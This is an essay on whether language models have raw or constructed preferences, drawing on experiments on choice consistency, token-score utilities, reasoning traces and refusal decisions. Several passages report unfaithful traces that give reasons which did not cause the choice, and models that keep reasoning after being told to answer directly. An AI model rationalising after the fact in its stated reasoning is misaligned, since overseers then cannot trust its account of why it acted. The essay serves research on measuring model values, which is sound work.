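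Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* that experts are a doubtful standard for what someone should like, so they measured how satisfied people were with their own choices. They let 43 women choose a poster to take home. Some first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Of the women who had not given reasons, 95% took a Monet or a Van Gogh, compared with only 64% of those who had, the rest of whom took a humorous picture such as a cat on a rope. When an experimenter telephoned about three and a half weeks later, the women who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters.

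Wilson and colleagues think people give reasons that are easy to put into words. A painting's colours or dull subject come to mind readily, even if they had little to do with the first impression, and the person adopts the opinion those reasons imply. Later, the person goes back to judging pictures as they did before. If that is right, a raw preference existed all along, and writing out reasons temporarily replaced it with a constructed one. The groups were small, and the women who hadn't written reasons were free to think about the posters, so the comparison is only a loose parallel to running a language model with thinking on and off. The study does show that asking for reasons can alter the preference a researcher wants to measure.

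### Does a preference have to come first?

Charles Plott, whose experiments had failed to get rid of the reversals, later explained them without giving up the idea of raw preferences. In 1996 he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, that people have consistent preferences but don't know them at first. Their early answers to an unfamiliar question are impulsive. With practice, feedback and real incentives, they find out what they want and their choices become stable. On this view, a researcher should give most weight to the choices people make after they have learned the task.

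Some evidence fits this. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, compared decisions inside and outside markets while varying incentives, repetition and feedback. Slovic credits them and two earlier experimenters with eradicating reversals in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Collins and James (2015) write more cautiously that the experiments reduced reversals. But a trader who loses money whenever her prices contradict her choices has a good reason to make them agree, whatever she wanted at the start. To show that traders discover their preferences, an experimenter would have to start people in different frames and see them arrive at the same ranking. If their rankings are consistent but differ from person to person according to the starting frame, they have only learned to be consistent.

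The philosopher Daniel Hausman doesn't think a preference has to exist before reasoning. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), he treats a preference as a total comparative evaluation, a judgement of how two options compare given everything the agent considers relevant. Few people have such judgements ready for gambles or university courses, and they normally reach them by reasoning. On this view, a ranking formed during deliberation is as much a preference as one that existed before. Hausman had nonetheless criticised the economists who tried to explain reversals away, calling their reaction dogmatic in a 1991 article that Slovic cites.

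Under Hausman's definition, a language model can properly form a preference by working out what two options involve and then ranking them. It falls short of the definition if it leaves out something it would treat as relevant on another occasion. The person who chooses the safer bet but puts a higher price on the other also seems to fall short, because what she considers relevant about the bets is the same in both tasks.

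In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden raised a different objection, against behavioural economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what each person would choose without them. They argue that this method treats a person as an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts them. A cafeteria customer may take whichever is at the front of the counter, cake or fruit. She might do so even with perfect information, attention and self-control, because she may feel a stronger desire for whatever she sees first. She makes no error in reasoning, so correcting for errors doesn't give the economist a ranking of cake and fruit.

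If a language model's letter-only answers differ from the answers it gives after reasoning, the difference alone doesn't show that either set is its true ranking. A researcher would need other evidence to treat the reasoning as interference, or to dismiss the quick answers as errors.

### Four cases

The distinction between raw and constructed preferences is too coarse for interpreting choices, because people use "constructed" to mean several things. The table separates four cases.

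| Case | How the answer comes about | When the question is the same | When the frame changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored ranking | The agent reports a ranking it already has | Same answer, apart from noise | Same answer |
| Ranking built the same way every time | The agent works the ranking out again from the same considerations | Same answer, apart from noise | Same answer, if the considerations stay the same |
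| Ranking built differently each time | The agent ranks by whatever considerations come up | Answers vary with the considerations | Answers shift towards the considerations that the frame brings up |
| No attitude | The agent answers without comparing the options | Random answers, or a fixed habit | Answers may follow wording, order or labels |

Arithmetic is a useful comparison for the first two rows. Most people remember that 7 × 8 is 56 but have to work out that 17 × 24 is 408, and the worked-out answer still comes out the same every time. So repeating a question can't show whether an agent has stored a ranking or rebuilds it the same way each time. A researcher would have to interfere with the reasoning to find out, for example by interrupting it or changing one of its inputs. The difference often doesn't matter for predicting choices, as long as the agent keeps using the same method.

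It matters much more if the considerations change. Simon et al. (2008) note that people are often unsure of their preferences and alter them while deciding. Suppose an agent picks option A 95% of the time when it reasons about safety and 55% of the time when it reasons about the size of the prize. If each consideration comes up half the time, the agent picks A 75% of the time, which is a softmax gap of 1.1. If the same options follow a story about an accident, and safety then comes up 80% of the time, the rate rises to 87% and the gap to 1.9. Both gaps correctly summarize the agent's choices, but each depends on how often each consideration came up.

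An agent with no attitude toward a question may answer it either erratically or very consistently. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political question at different times, as though they had no opinion to report. A language model with no attitude may instead give the same answer every time. Several of the models in Seror's moral survey picked "Option 1" in every round, which is perfectly stable but probably isn't evidence of how they view the statements.

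### Orderly choices from an arbitrary start

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), gave reasons to doubt that consistency tests rule out preferences that people make up on the spot. They showed 55 business students six products and asked the students whether they would buy each one for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then named the most they would pay for each product. A random draw decided which of the two answers counted, and the students knew they might really buy something.

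The digits carry no information about the products, but students with high digits offered far more. These are the average offers for four of the products from the 20% of students with the lowest digits and the 20% with the highest.

| Last two digits | Cordless trackball | Cordless keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
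| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

In each row, students offered more for the keyboard than for the trackball, as did over 95% of all the students, and more for the rare wine than for the average one. But students with high digits would pay more for a trackball than students with low digits would pay for a keyboard. An irrelevant number therefore strongly affected how much students would pay, even though they ranked similar products consistently.

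Ariely and colleagues suggest how this can happen. A student may begin with only a range of acceptable prices, say $5 to $30 for an average wine and $10 to $50 for a rare one. If her social security digits are 25 and she is asked whether she would buy the average wine for $25, her range doesn't settle the answer. Suppose she says yes. To be consistent, she must then value the average wine at $25 or more, and the rare one higher still. Someone who remembers all her past choices and accepts transitivity will never violate it, even if her first choice was arbitrary. Her purchases could satisfy GARP and yield a utility function, but a different social security number would have led to a different one.

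Researchers dispute the size of such effects. In a second experiment, people who had first considered hearing an unpleasant noise for 50 cents demanded about 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for those who had first considered 10 cents. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated that experiment in 2014 and found a much weaker effect. The logical point holds even if the effect is small, because a consistency test does not examine where the first valuation came from.

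Coherence of this kind can't arise in quite the same way in language models. A model that answers every question in a fresh conversation has no earlier answers to stay consistent with, so agreement across thousands of conversations must come from something else, such as a lasting ranking or a method it applies each time. If a researcher asks many questions in one conversation, the model can read its earlier answers and stick to them, so a good consistency score is much weaker evidence. An arbitrary starting point could also come from training, and every conversation would then inherit it. Steady rankings with arbitrary exchange rates would be a problem for calculations like the one in which GPT-4o appeared to trade ten American lives for one Japanese life, because those rely on the size of the utility gaps as well as the order of the outcomes.

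### Human feedback data

Some of the data used to train language models may have the same weakness. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's responses, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the first model to give responses that the second scores highly. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) sorts the human judgements into genuine preferences, constructed preferences, non-attitudes and measurement artifacts (for instance, when the rater misread the task).

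Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses on a 100-point scale, for people who had rated an identical exchange more than once with scores at least 15 points apart. They found 44 cases. In one, a person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed this case and 24 others as non-attitudes. They attributed 14 to constructed preferences, including one where a person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That answer could seem either balanced or evasive. They classed four cases as artifacts and only one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

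The researchers picked these cases for being inconsistent, so the proportions don't imply that most ratings in the dataset reflect no preference. The classification also depends on content. A shifting score counts as a non-attitude for a greeting, because there is little to prefer, but as a constructed preference for a contested question, which can be fairly judged in several ways. This is a sensible guess about the raters' thinking, but the scores alone don't establish it.

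In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Less consistent raters also judged prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, so the errors didn't cancel out. Removing these raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but Ghafouri and colleagues have not shown that removing them produces a better-behaved model.

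They call a preference genuine if it stays stable over time, survives rewording, predicts behaviour and fits with related attitudes. A ranking that someone rebuilds in the same way every time would pass all four tests, so a preference can be genuine in their sense without being raw. Including such rankings may be exactly what one wants for training data.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic about utility functions for reasoning models might argue as follows.

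1. The methods recover a utility only from an ordering fixed before the choice.
2. A reasoning model's ordering is formed during the choice.
3. So no utility is recovered.

The argument looks valid, but almost every important word in it can mean two things.

| Words | One meaning | Another meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "recover a utility" (1 and 3) | Find numbers that fit the choices | Measure a ranking that produced the choices |
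| "ordering" (1 and 2) | The ranking the agent reaches on one occasion | The pattern across all its choices |
| "fixed before" (1) | The same on every occasion | Already there when the question arrives |
| "the choice" (1 and 2) | The final letter | Everything from the question to the letter |
| "a reasoning model" (2) | The trained weights | One run, with its own trace |
| "formed during" (2) | Worked out afresh, with the same result each time | Settled by whatever the trace happens to bring up |

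Premise 1 is false if "recover" means finding numbers that fit the choices and "fixed before" means already present when the question arrives. Afriat's theorem applies to purchases regardless of what produced them. For example, a one-line program that spends half its budget on each good never has a ranking, yet a utility function fits its purchases exactly.

If "fixed before" means that the ordering is the same on every occasion, premise 1 is much more plausible, since both methods pool many choices and look for one ordering behind them. But then premise 2 is relevant only if the ordering also changes from one occasion to the next. A model can form its ranking while it answers and still form the same one every time, just as a person can work out 17 × 24 afresh and get the same answer. And if "the choice" means only the final letter, a ranking that the model reaches in its trace exists before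 the choice.

The sceptic's objection is stronger if "recover" means measuring a ranking that existed before the question. If a model forms its ranking only as it reasons, the fitted utilities can't measure a raw preference. This limits what someone may claim about the model's values, but the utilities may still summarise its choices accurately and predict new ones.

A version that threatens the fit itself would have to run like this:

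1. One set of utilities accounts for a model's choices only if they follow a single ordering, apart from noise unrelated to the content of the options.
2. A reasoning model's traces bring up different considerations on different occasions, and these change how it orders the options.
3. So no single set of utilities accounts for its choices.

This argument is valid, but whether its second premise is true depends on the model and the questions. The premise holds for a model if its reasoning traces about a gamble sometimes focus on safety and sometimes on the prize, and its choices across many other gambles shift together with that focus. It fails if the traces differ only in wording and lead to the same ranking each time, even though the model wrote out every ranking from scratch.

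## Answering with and without written reasoning

Comparing a model's answers with and without written reasoning may not reveal its raw preference. In this comparison, a researcher asks the model for only the letter of its choice, then asks again with a full reasoning trace. The researcher treats the immediate answer as the model's initial ranking and attributes any difference to the trace. This assumes that the model doesn't construct a preference while answering immediately, and that the trace produces the answer it ends with. Either assumption could be wrong, and it is hard to get an immediate answer from many models.

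### Token scores as utilities

Buchanan and Foster work out exactly what an immediate answer measures. They start from the last step of the process, in which software applies the softmax formula to the token scores and draws a token. This draw is equivalent to adding random noise to every score and writing the token with the highest total,

Uᵢ = uᵢ + τεᵢ

where uᵢ is the score of token i, τ is the temperature, and εᵢ is independent noise that follows the double-exponential (Gumbel) curve. To prove this, hold the noise on token i fixed. The chance that every rival falls below token i is then a product with one factor per rival, because the noise terms are independent. Averaging that product over all values of εᵢ gives

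P(i) = 1 / Σⱼ exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ)

and multiplying top and bottom by exp(uᵢ/τ) turns this into softmax. The model's choice rule is therefore a random utility model, not just something similar to one. The token score plays the part of the average utility, and the temperature sets the amount of noise.

Economists who study people never observe the average utility, so they estimate it from choices after assuming how the noise is distributed. With an open-weight model, they can read it directly from the model's scores.

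Scores also allow a better correction for position. For the model that prefers a car by a gap of 1 and favours the letter A by a gap of 5, averaging the answers over both orders left a gap of only 0.03. In its scores, A leads by 6 when the car is option A and by 4 when the car is option B. Half the difference between these leads is 1, the true gap. Buchanan and Foster apply this correction throughout.

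### The portfolio experiment

Each question in their experiment offers two investment portfolios, each described by an expected return between 2% and 18% and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the returns vary) between 10% and 55%. The prompt ends with "I choose Option", so the next token should be a letter. They put these questions to twelve models, all answering without thinking. They read the scores for the seven open-weight models. For the five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they mostly had to sample answers, usually 20 to 50 times per question.

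Before fitting a utility function, the researchers checked whether the choices were orderly enough for one to describe them. They used six indices, each running from 0 to 1.

| Index | What a perfect score requires | Range across the twelve models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | All probability goes to the letters on offer | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | When A and B are the same portfolio, both letters are equally likely | 0.000 to 0.836 |
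| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and less risk is the likelier choice | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Choices among three portfolios never form a cycle | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Continuity | Between a worse portfolio and a better one lies a point of indifference | 1.000 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a third portfolio that is worse than both leaves the odds between them unchanged | 0.122 to 0.920 |

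Monotonicity is an easy test because a model can pass it without weighing risk against return. Transitivity is a harder test, and most models scored above 0.95 on it. These results suggest that each model applies one ordering to the portfolios.

The failures all involve features that should not matter. Several models put nearly all their probability on one letter when the two portfolios were identical. Buchanan and Foster's appendix shows that position also affected choices between different portfolios. In the seven open-weight models, position never decided the choice when one portfolio was better on both counts, but it decided 42% of the choices between portfolios the model valued about equally and 14% of the choices that traded return against risk, which are the ones that reveal an attitude to risk. These results contradict the argument in the main text that the failure has no economic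 consequence because the investor gets the same portfolio either way.

The index for irrelevant alternatives is harder to interpret because it also depends on how strongly a model's scores respond in general. Gemma 4's index was 0.122, which corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds, and Llama 3.1 8B's was 0.920, a change of about 17%. But Llama's scores also barely respond to the portfolios themselves. Relative to the effect of one extra percentage point of return, the irrelevant option moved Llama's choices roughly twice as much as Gemma's.

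To estimate attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster assume the utility function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. A positive β means that the model dislikes risk. They then assume that the gap between the two letters' scores equals κ times the gap in V, where κ is a constant for each model.

All twelve models had a positive β, ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011. Suppose option A returns 6% with a standard deviation of 15%, and option B returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. A model with a β of 0.0054 is indifferent between them. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B has a β of 0.0031 and should pick B about 63% of the time. Mistral's Ministral 3 8B has a β of 0.0114 and should pick A about 61% of the time.

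The sign of β was more stable than its size. When Buchanan and Foster rewrote the prompt as a compact list of the same numbers, Ministral's β fell to 0.0043 and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, which is close to indifference to risk. Either change would reverse the predicted choice between the two portfolios above. If a model has a stored attitude to risk, changing the prompt's layout shouldn't alter it this much.

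### The same models with a trace

In another appendix, Buchanan and Foster asked four of the open-weight models to explain their reasoning before choosing. Writing about return and risk might lead a model to pay less attention to which portfolio came first. In the table, a positive number means a bias towards the first portfolio. The last two columns divide the bias by κ to give the extra expected return that would have about the same effect on the choice.

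| Model | Bias in score, no trace | Bias in score, with trace | Equivalent return, no trace | Equivalent return, with trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 | 2.628 | 4.5 points | 14.4 points |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.384 | 1.520 | 3.9 points | 6.4 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.717 | 2.134 | 2.9 points | 8.2 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.305 | −1.141 | 1.0 points | −1.9 points |

The conversion matters because reasoning also raised κ in all four models, so their scores responded more strongly to everything. The bias still grew after the conversion accounted for this. For Llama, coming first was worth about as much as 14 percentage points of return, when the returns ranged only from 2% to 18%.

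The change of sign in Qwen 3 8B is weaker evidence. On portfolio pairs drawn at random, this model already favoured the second option without written reasoning, so the direction of its bias depends partly on which pairs a researcher picks. Risk aversion fell by over 40% in Llama and Ministral but rose by about a quarter in the other two models.

Buchanan and Foster suggest that a reasoning trace may make the choice also depend on the path the reasoning takes, or may rationalise the bias. The models tested were small and predate the current generation, and other experiments have found that thinking makes choices more consistent. Still, the results show that writing an argument about the options doesn't necessarily make a choice depend more on them.

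### From a letter to an outcome

The proof about softmax holds for every token a language model writes. After the words "The capital of France is", "Paris" scores far above "Lyon", so by the same proof it has the higher utility. Nobody would conclude from this that the model prefers Paris to Lyon. In their slides for an economics conference, *Do LLMs Have a Utility Function?* (2026), Buchanan and Foster describe the score as "a cardinal utility index over tokens". Because the index is over tokens, the proof gives a utility for writing the letter A. That utility may be high because A stands for the better portfolio, because A comes first, or because letters like it often follow such a prompt.

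To get from letters to portfolios, they must also assume that κ is the same for every pair and that position adds a constant. The evidence for this assumption is mixed. Their formula accounted for 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' scores on the pairs they selected for estimating β, but only 48% to 71% on pairs drawn at random, perhaps because those pairs differ less and other factors account for more of the variation. The two samples still gave similar estimates of β, and this agreement matters most for measuring risk aversion.

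They also tested the method on models they had trained to have a known utility function. They adjusted the weights of Llama 3.1 8B until the gap between its letter scores followed V with β set to 0.0001, and made a second version with β set to 0.0045. On pairs that neither version had seen in training, they recovered β values of 0.000087 and 0.00456. So the method works when a model's letter scores follow a function of the outcomes. Judging by the six indices and the fit, the scores of a model without this training partly follow such a function.

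A different objection concerns the word "raw". Buchanan and Foster describe what they recover as "the default preference a model brings before it reasons". That is fair if "reasons" refers only to written reasoning. But to produce even one token, a model passes the whole prompt through dozens of layers of computation, called a forward pass. It may compare the returns, allow for the risk and rank the options during that pass, much as a person can glance at two prices and work out which is lower without writing anything down.

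A forward pass on the same prompt gives the same scores each time, apart from small numerical differences, so repeating the question can't show whether the model had stored its ranking. A one-token answer has no written reasoning, but it may still be a constructed preference. The large effect of the compact layout suggests construction, at least for Llama and Ministral, since only the presentation of the numbers had changed.

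### Models that reason anyway

A researcher who can read an open-weight model's scores can stop it from writing anything. Researchers without that access have to rely on settings and instructions, which often fail.

In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models with thinking turned off, or at the lowest setting if it could not be turned off. A separate model judged whether the text around each answer contained an explicit inference step, such as a calculation or an elimination. The researchers then added an instruction to give the final answer directly without any reasoning.

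| Type of question | Answers with visible inference, thinking off | The same, with the instruction added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no | 5.15% | 0.12% |
| Multiple choice | 45.57% | 5.39% |
| Open-ended | 99.69% | 62.00% |

Rewording a question can change how often a model writes out its reasoning, even when the content stays the same. Lei and colleagues took multiple-choice questions with numerical answers and rewrote them for one model, Qwen3-32B. It reasoned visibly in 87% of its answers to the original versions, but in 37% when the question proposed an answer and asked whether it was right. Forced choices between A and B are therefore fairly easy to get without written reasoning. An instruction to answer only with a letter probably works most of the time, but the researcher should still check the output. These figures cover only reasoning in the text a user can see.

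Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, studied how comparisons of answers with and without reasoning are affected when nobody checks whether models reason despite being asked to answer directly. They found that 16 of 20 published comparisons had no safeguard against this. They gave 29 open-weight models maths and logic questions in three ways: asking for step-by-step reasoning, asking for the answer alone, or forcing an immediate answer by writing its opening themselves and allowing the model at most 16 more tokens.

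Many models wrote at length when asked for only the answer. Even when Ariel and colleagues told them never to show any working, the models gave long answers to arithmetic problems about a third of the time. Some long answers only restate the question, without any reasoning. In the study's main runs, between 44% and 68% of long answers, depending on the set of questions, contained a real step towards the solution.

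When asked for the answer alone, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode off, still gave long answers to 79% of competition maths questions. Such answers shrink the measured effect of reasoning. Step-by-step prompting raised the model's accuracy by 2.7 points compared with the answers it gave on request, but by 16.0 points compared with its forced answers.

The same dilution would affect a study of preferences. Suppose a model picks the sure 10 tokens 80% of the time without reasoning and 50% of the time with it. If 40% of its supposedly immediate answers contain reasoning, and it picks the sure 10 tokens in half of those too, the researcher will record 68% instead of 80% and report a difference of 18 points instead of 30. Ariel and colleagues suggest correcting for this using the share of long answers. Their correction worked on maths but failed on questions about Wikipedia passages,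 where many correct answers are long names. They also found that models were more likely to write at length on harder maths questions. If that carries over to preferences, models will be least likely to answer immediately on close comparisons, where reasoning has the most room to change a choice.

Forcing the answer avoids the dilution, but it can disturb the choice. When Lei and colleagues started four models' replies with "The answer is" and an open box, accuracy on multiple-choice questions was about 13 points lower than when they told the models not to reason. Most models hardly reasoned under that instruction, so lost reasoning explains little of the drop. Some replies left the box empty or put working inside it, which suggests that the unusual opening was a problem. Buchanan and Foster use a milder opening of the same kind, "I choose Option".

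Researchers can't switch off reasoning in the newest models. According to Ariel and colleagues, this is now true of Google's flagship model as well as Anthropic's and OpenAI's. On Claude Fable 5, researchers can get around this by forcing the model to call a tool, because the response then starts with the call and contains no thinking. Anthropic's documentation lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 among the newer models that do not support forced tool calls.

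Claude models may also skip thinking on a simple request even when thinking is on, and a short question about 10 tokens and a coin flip might well count as simple. Some "thinking on" answers could therefore have no reasoning trace, and a researcher would have to check each response for a thinking block. Some recent products, called decision models, never write reasoning and only score a fixed set of options in a single pass. One-token measurements describe how those products choose, regardless of what they show about a model that normally thinks first.

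### Whether the trace makes the choice

If a clean comparison yields answer A without a trace and B with one, then the trace, or something that comes with it, changed the answer. If both answers are A, the reasoning in the trace may have led to A independently, or it may only have supplied reasons for a choice the model would have made anyway, which is after-the-fact rationalisation.

A trace is faithful if the considerations in it are the ones that determined the answer. An unfaithful trace can still cause the answer. If a trace discusses only risk and return, but its conclusion reverses when the two portfolios are listed in the opposite order, then the order influenced the choice without appearing among the reasons. That trace is not faithful, though it may still have determined the final letter. Conversely, a trace that doesn't affect the answer may correctly describe what the model had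 computed before writing it.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, looked for the point at which a decision forms, in this case whether a model complies with a request or refuses it. They tested four open-weight reasoning models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, on thousands of harmful and harmless requests. Although they did not study preferences between outcomes, several of their tests would also work on choices between gambles.

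The researchers recorded each model's internal activity at the first token of its reasoning trace and trained a probe to predict from it whether the final response would be a refusal. Given a random refusal and a random compliance, the probe scored the refusal higher 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. The first word itself predicted almost nothing, so the information was in the activity. A similar probe did poorly over most of the request but improved sharply near the end. The decision, or something closely related to it, seems to form as the model finishes reading.

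A probe may pick up a property of the question that predicts the answer without being the answer. With the gambles, for example, the activity might contain the size of the prize, and a probe could then predict the choice of a model that won't compare the options until it writes its trace. The activity at the first token also depends only on the question and that token. If a model answers A in half its runs on one question and B in the other half, the probe will make practically the same prediction for every run and be wrong about half the time. High accuracy across many questions shows that the model strongly favors one answer on most of them, but it can't show when the model decides on a question where its answers are closely split.

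**Cutting the trace short.** Ri and colleagues sampled eight reasoning traces for each request, cut each trace at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its length, and drew eight final responses from every shortened trace. They measured disagreement as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of the eight responses that were refusals. This equals 1 if the responses split evenly and 0 if they all agree. It would average 0.875 if each response were a fair coin flip. At 20% of the trace, average disagreement was already below 0.2, and it fell further as they kept more of the trace. They conclude that the opening of a trace mostly determines where the thinking ends up.

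Low disagreement at 20% doesn't quite establish that, because it only means that the model would answer firmly if it had to stop there. The model could give a firm refusal at 20% and a firm yes at 100%, and disagreement would be low at both points. Ruling this out requires comparing the answers themselves, which Ri and colleagues did for the two extremes, using 32 responses to each request with thinking and 32 without. Between 70% and 97% of requests got the same majority answer both ways, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful. So thinking usually didn't change the decision, but in the least stable case it reversed the decision on nearly a third of requests.

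The most direct test examines reasoning traces that switch between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. The researchers had three other models label each sentence of a trace as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance, or neither. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched at least once. For each switch, the researchers cut the trace just before it and again at the end of the stretch that leaned the new way, and drew 100 final responses from each point.

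The switch made no statistically significant difference to the responses in 71% to 92% of cases. About three quarters of all switches happened when at least 95% of the responses already gave the same answer. A trace may therefore include a reconsideration that doesn't change the answer. When a switch did have an effect, the responses moved in the direction of the new sentences 87% to 98% of the time.

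**Inserting text.** Ri and colleagues also tested existing methods for making models safer, some of which add sentences to the trace. Placing a short safety reminder at the start of the trace cut the rate at which Olmo-3-7B-Think complied with harmful requests from 70.6% to 30.7%, and raised its refusals of harmless requests from 21.2% to 49.1%. An opening written by someone else can therefore cause large changes in the model's decision. Text the model writes itself usually has less effect, perhaps because the same activity in the model that favours a refusal also produces an opening that favours one.

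### What each result would imply

Researchers could run the same tests on the choice between a guaranteed 10 tokens and a 50% chance of 22. The table gives the most natural interpretation of each result.

| Result | Reading |
| --- | --- |
| The answer is the same with no trace, with a trace cut anywhere, and with a full trace | The trace did not form the ranking. The model either stored it or built it while processing the question |
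| The answer changes when the model reasons, and every trace ends the same way | The model builds its ranking in the trace, by a steady method such as computing averages |
| Traces on the same question end differently, and each answer becomes firm after a particular consideration appears | The model builds its ranking in the trace, from considerations that vary |
| The stated reasons vary from trace to trace but the answer does not | The reasons are probably rationalisation |
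| An inserted sentence changes the answer | Text in the trace can move the choice, whether or not the model's own sentences usually do |

None of these results identifies a raw preference. The first comes closest, but it fits equally well with a ranking that the model constructs in the forward pass. To tell a raw preference from a constructed one, a researcher would have to change the frame, as Buchanan and Foster did with their compact prompt, or interfere with the model's internal activity. The tests are better at showing that a preference was constructed. If resampling a trace from just before the words "the sure amount carries no risk" produces varied answers, and resampling from just after them doesn't, the remark about risk settled the choice on that question.

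The fourth result also needs careful interpretation, because two different arguments can be sound and support the same option. A stronger test would be to delete the stated reason or replace it with its opposite. If the model still takes the 10 tokens after a trace that favors the gamble, the argument didn't cause the choice.

The findings on refusals may not apply to gambles, because developers train models heavily on which requests to refuse, which would make an early and stable decision more likely. Ri and colleagues cite 2026 work by Boppana and others and by Cox and others on reasoning tasks, in which the final answer was often readable at the start of the trace for easy questions but much less so for hard ones. If choices between gambles follow the same pattern, a model would settle the choice between a kayak and an asteroid strike before writing anything, and the trace would have the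 most influence when two options are close. Close pairs also contribute most to a fitted utility function, because they show the sizes of the gaps between options. A researcher could therefore find that traces rarely affect choices on average and still be fitting utilities to choices that the traces decided.

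## What reasoning does to the consistency of choices

Three experiments from 2026 compared how consistently language models choose with less and with more reasoning. In all three, models were usually more consistent when they reasoned, but the gains varied greatly between models and much of the inconsistency remained. Reasoning may produce these gains by removing noise from a preference the model already had, or it may create the consistency that researchers then measure.

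### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

Suppose a model prefers A to B, and A⁺ is a better version of A. The model should then prefer A⁺ to B. If it picks B over A⁺, its preferences form a cycle, because it ranks A⁺ above A, A above B, and B above A⁺. Ajayi and colleagues looked for failures of this kind.

The researchers took outcomes from the list that Mazeika and colleagues had used, and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. In one ladder, step 4 is the original outcome, "A human is happy for ten minutes." Step 1 is a faint flicker of contentment, and step 7 is happiness more intense than anything the person has ever felt. After an audit, they kept 100 ladders. Each model then chose between every step and each of 30 fixed statements, 10 times in each order, for a total of about 420,000 questions per model.

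For one ladder and one fixed statement, the shares of trials in which the model picks the ladder's option form a curve with seven points. Ajayi and colleagues call the curve strictly monotone if it never falls:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

| Curve | Step 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rising | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 | Passes |
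| One dip | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.95 | Fails |
| Flat | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Passes |

Ajayi and colleagues' slides show a real failure by GLM-4.5 Hybrid, a Chinese open-weight model. When it compared the happiness ladder with saving one alligator from death, it picked the human's happiness less often at step 4 than at step 3, and less often at step 7 than at step 6.

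A model that picks step 4 over the fixed statement in 90% of trials and step 5 in 80% prefers both steps to the statement, so the dip from 90% to 80% is not a cycle. The dip still conflicts with a simple random utility model, in which a better option should be chosen at least as often.

The table shows the six models that the researchers ran both ways. The last two columns give the share of curves with a statistically reliable upward trend, according to the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which allows local dips.

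| Model | Strictly monotone, thinking off | Strictly monotone, thinking on | Upward trend, thinking off | Upward trend, thinking on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
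| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Thinking helped all three GPT-5.4 models a great deal. Outside that family, the three changes average out to slightly less than zero.

The upward trend became rarer in all six models, which flat curves could explain. A model that always picks the happy human over a kayak, however faint the happiness, gets seven 1s, with neither a dip nor a trend. If thinking makes choices more decisive, more curves will stay at 0 or 1 throughout. Such a curve is coherent, but it doesn't show whether the model is sensitive to the steps. The curves of Opus 4.6, the top scorer, were notably flat on average. Some of the gain in strict monotonicity may therefore come from easier comparisons rather than better ordering. Scoring only the curves that differ between step 1 and step 7 would show how much of the gain does.

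Ajayi and colleagues also checked whether the steps help to predict choices that the fit hasn't seen. For each ladder, they fitted

P(ladder option) = σ(α + β(t − 4) + γ_c)

to 80% of the pairs, where t is the step, γ_c allows for how attractive fixed statement c is, and σ turns the sum into a probability. They scored the fit on the other 20% by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher probability to a trial in which the model picked the ladder's option than to one in which it didn't. The average AUC over all models was 91.8%, compared with 66.4% when they shuffled the step labels. So the models do respond to the steps, even where the order isn't perfect.

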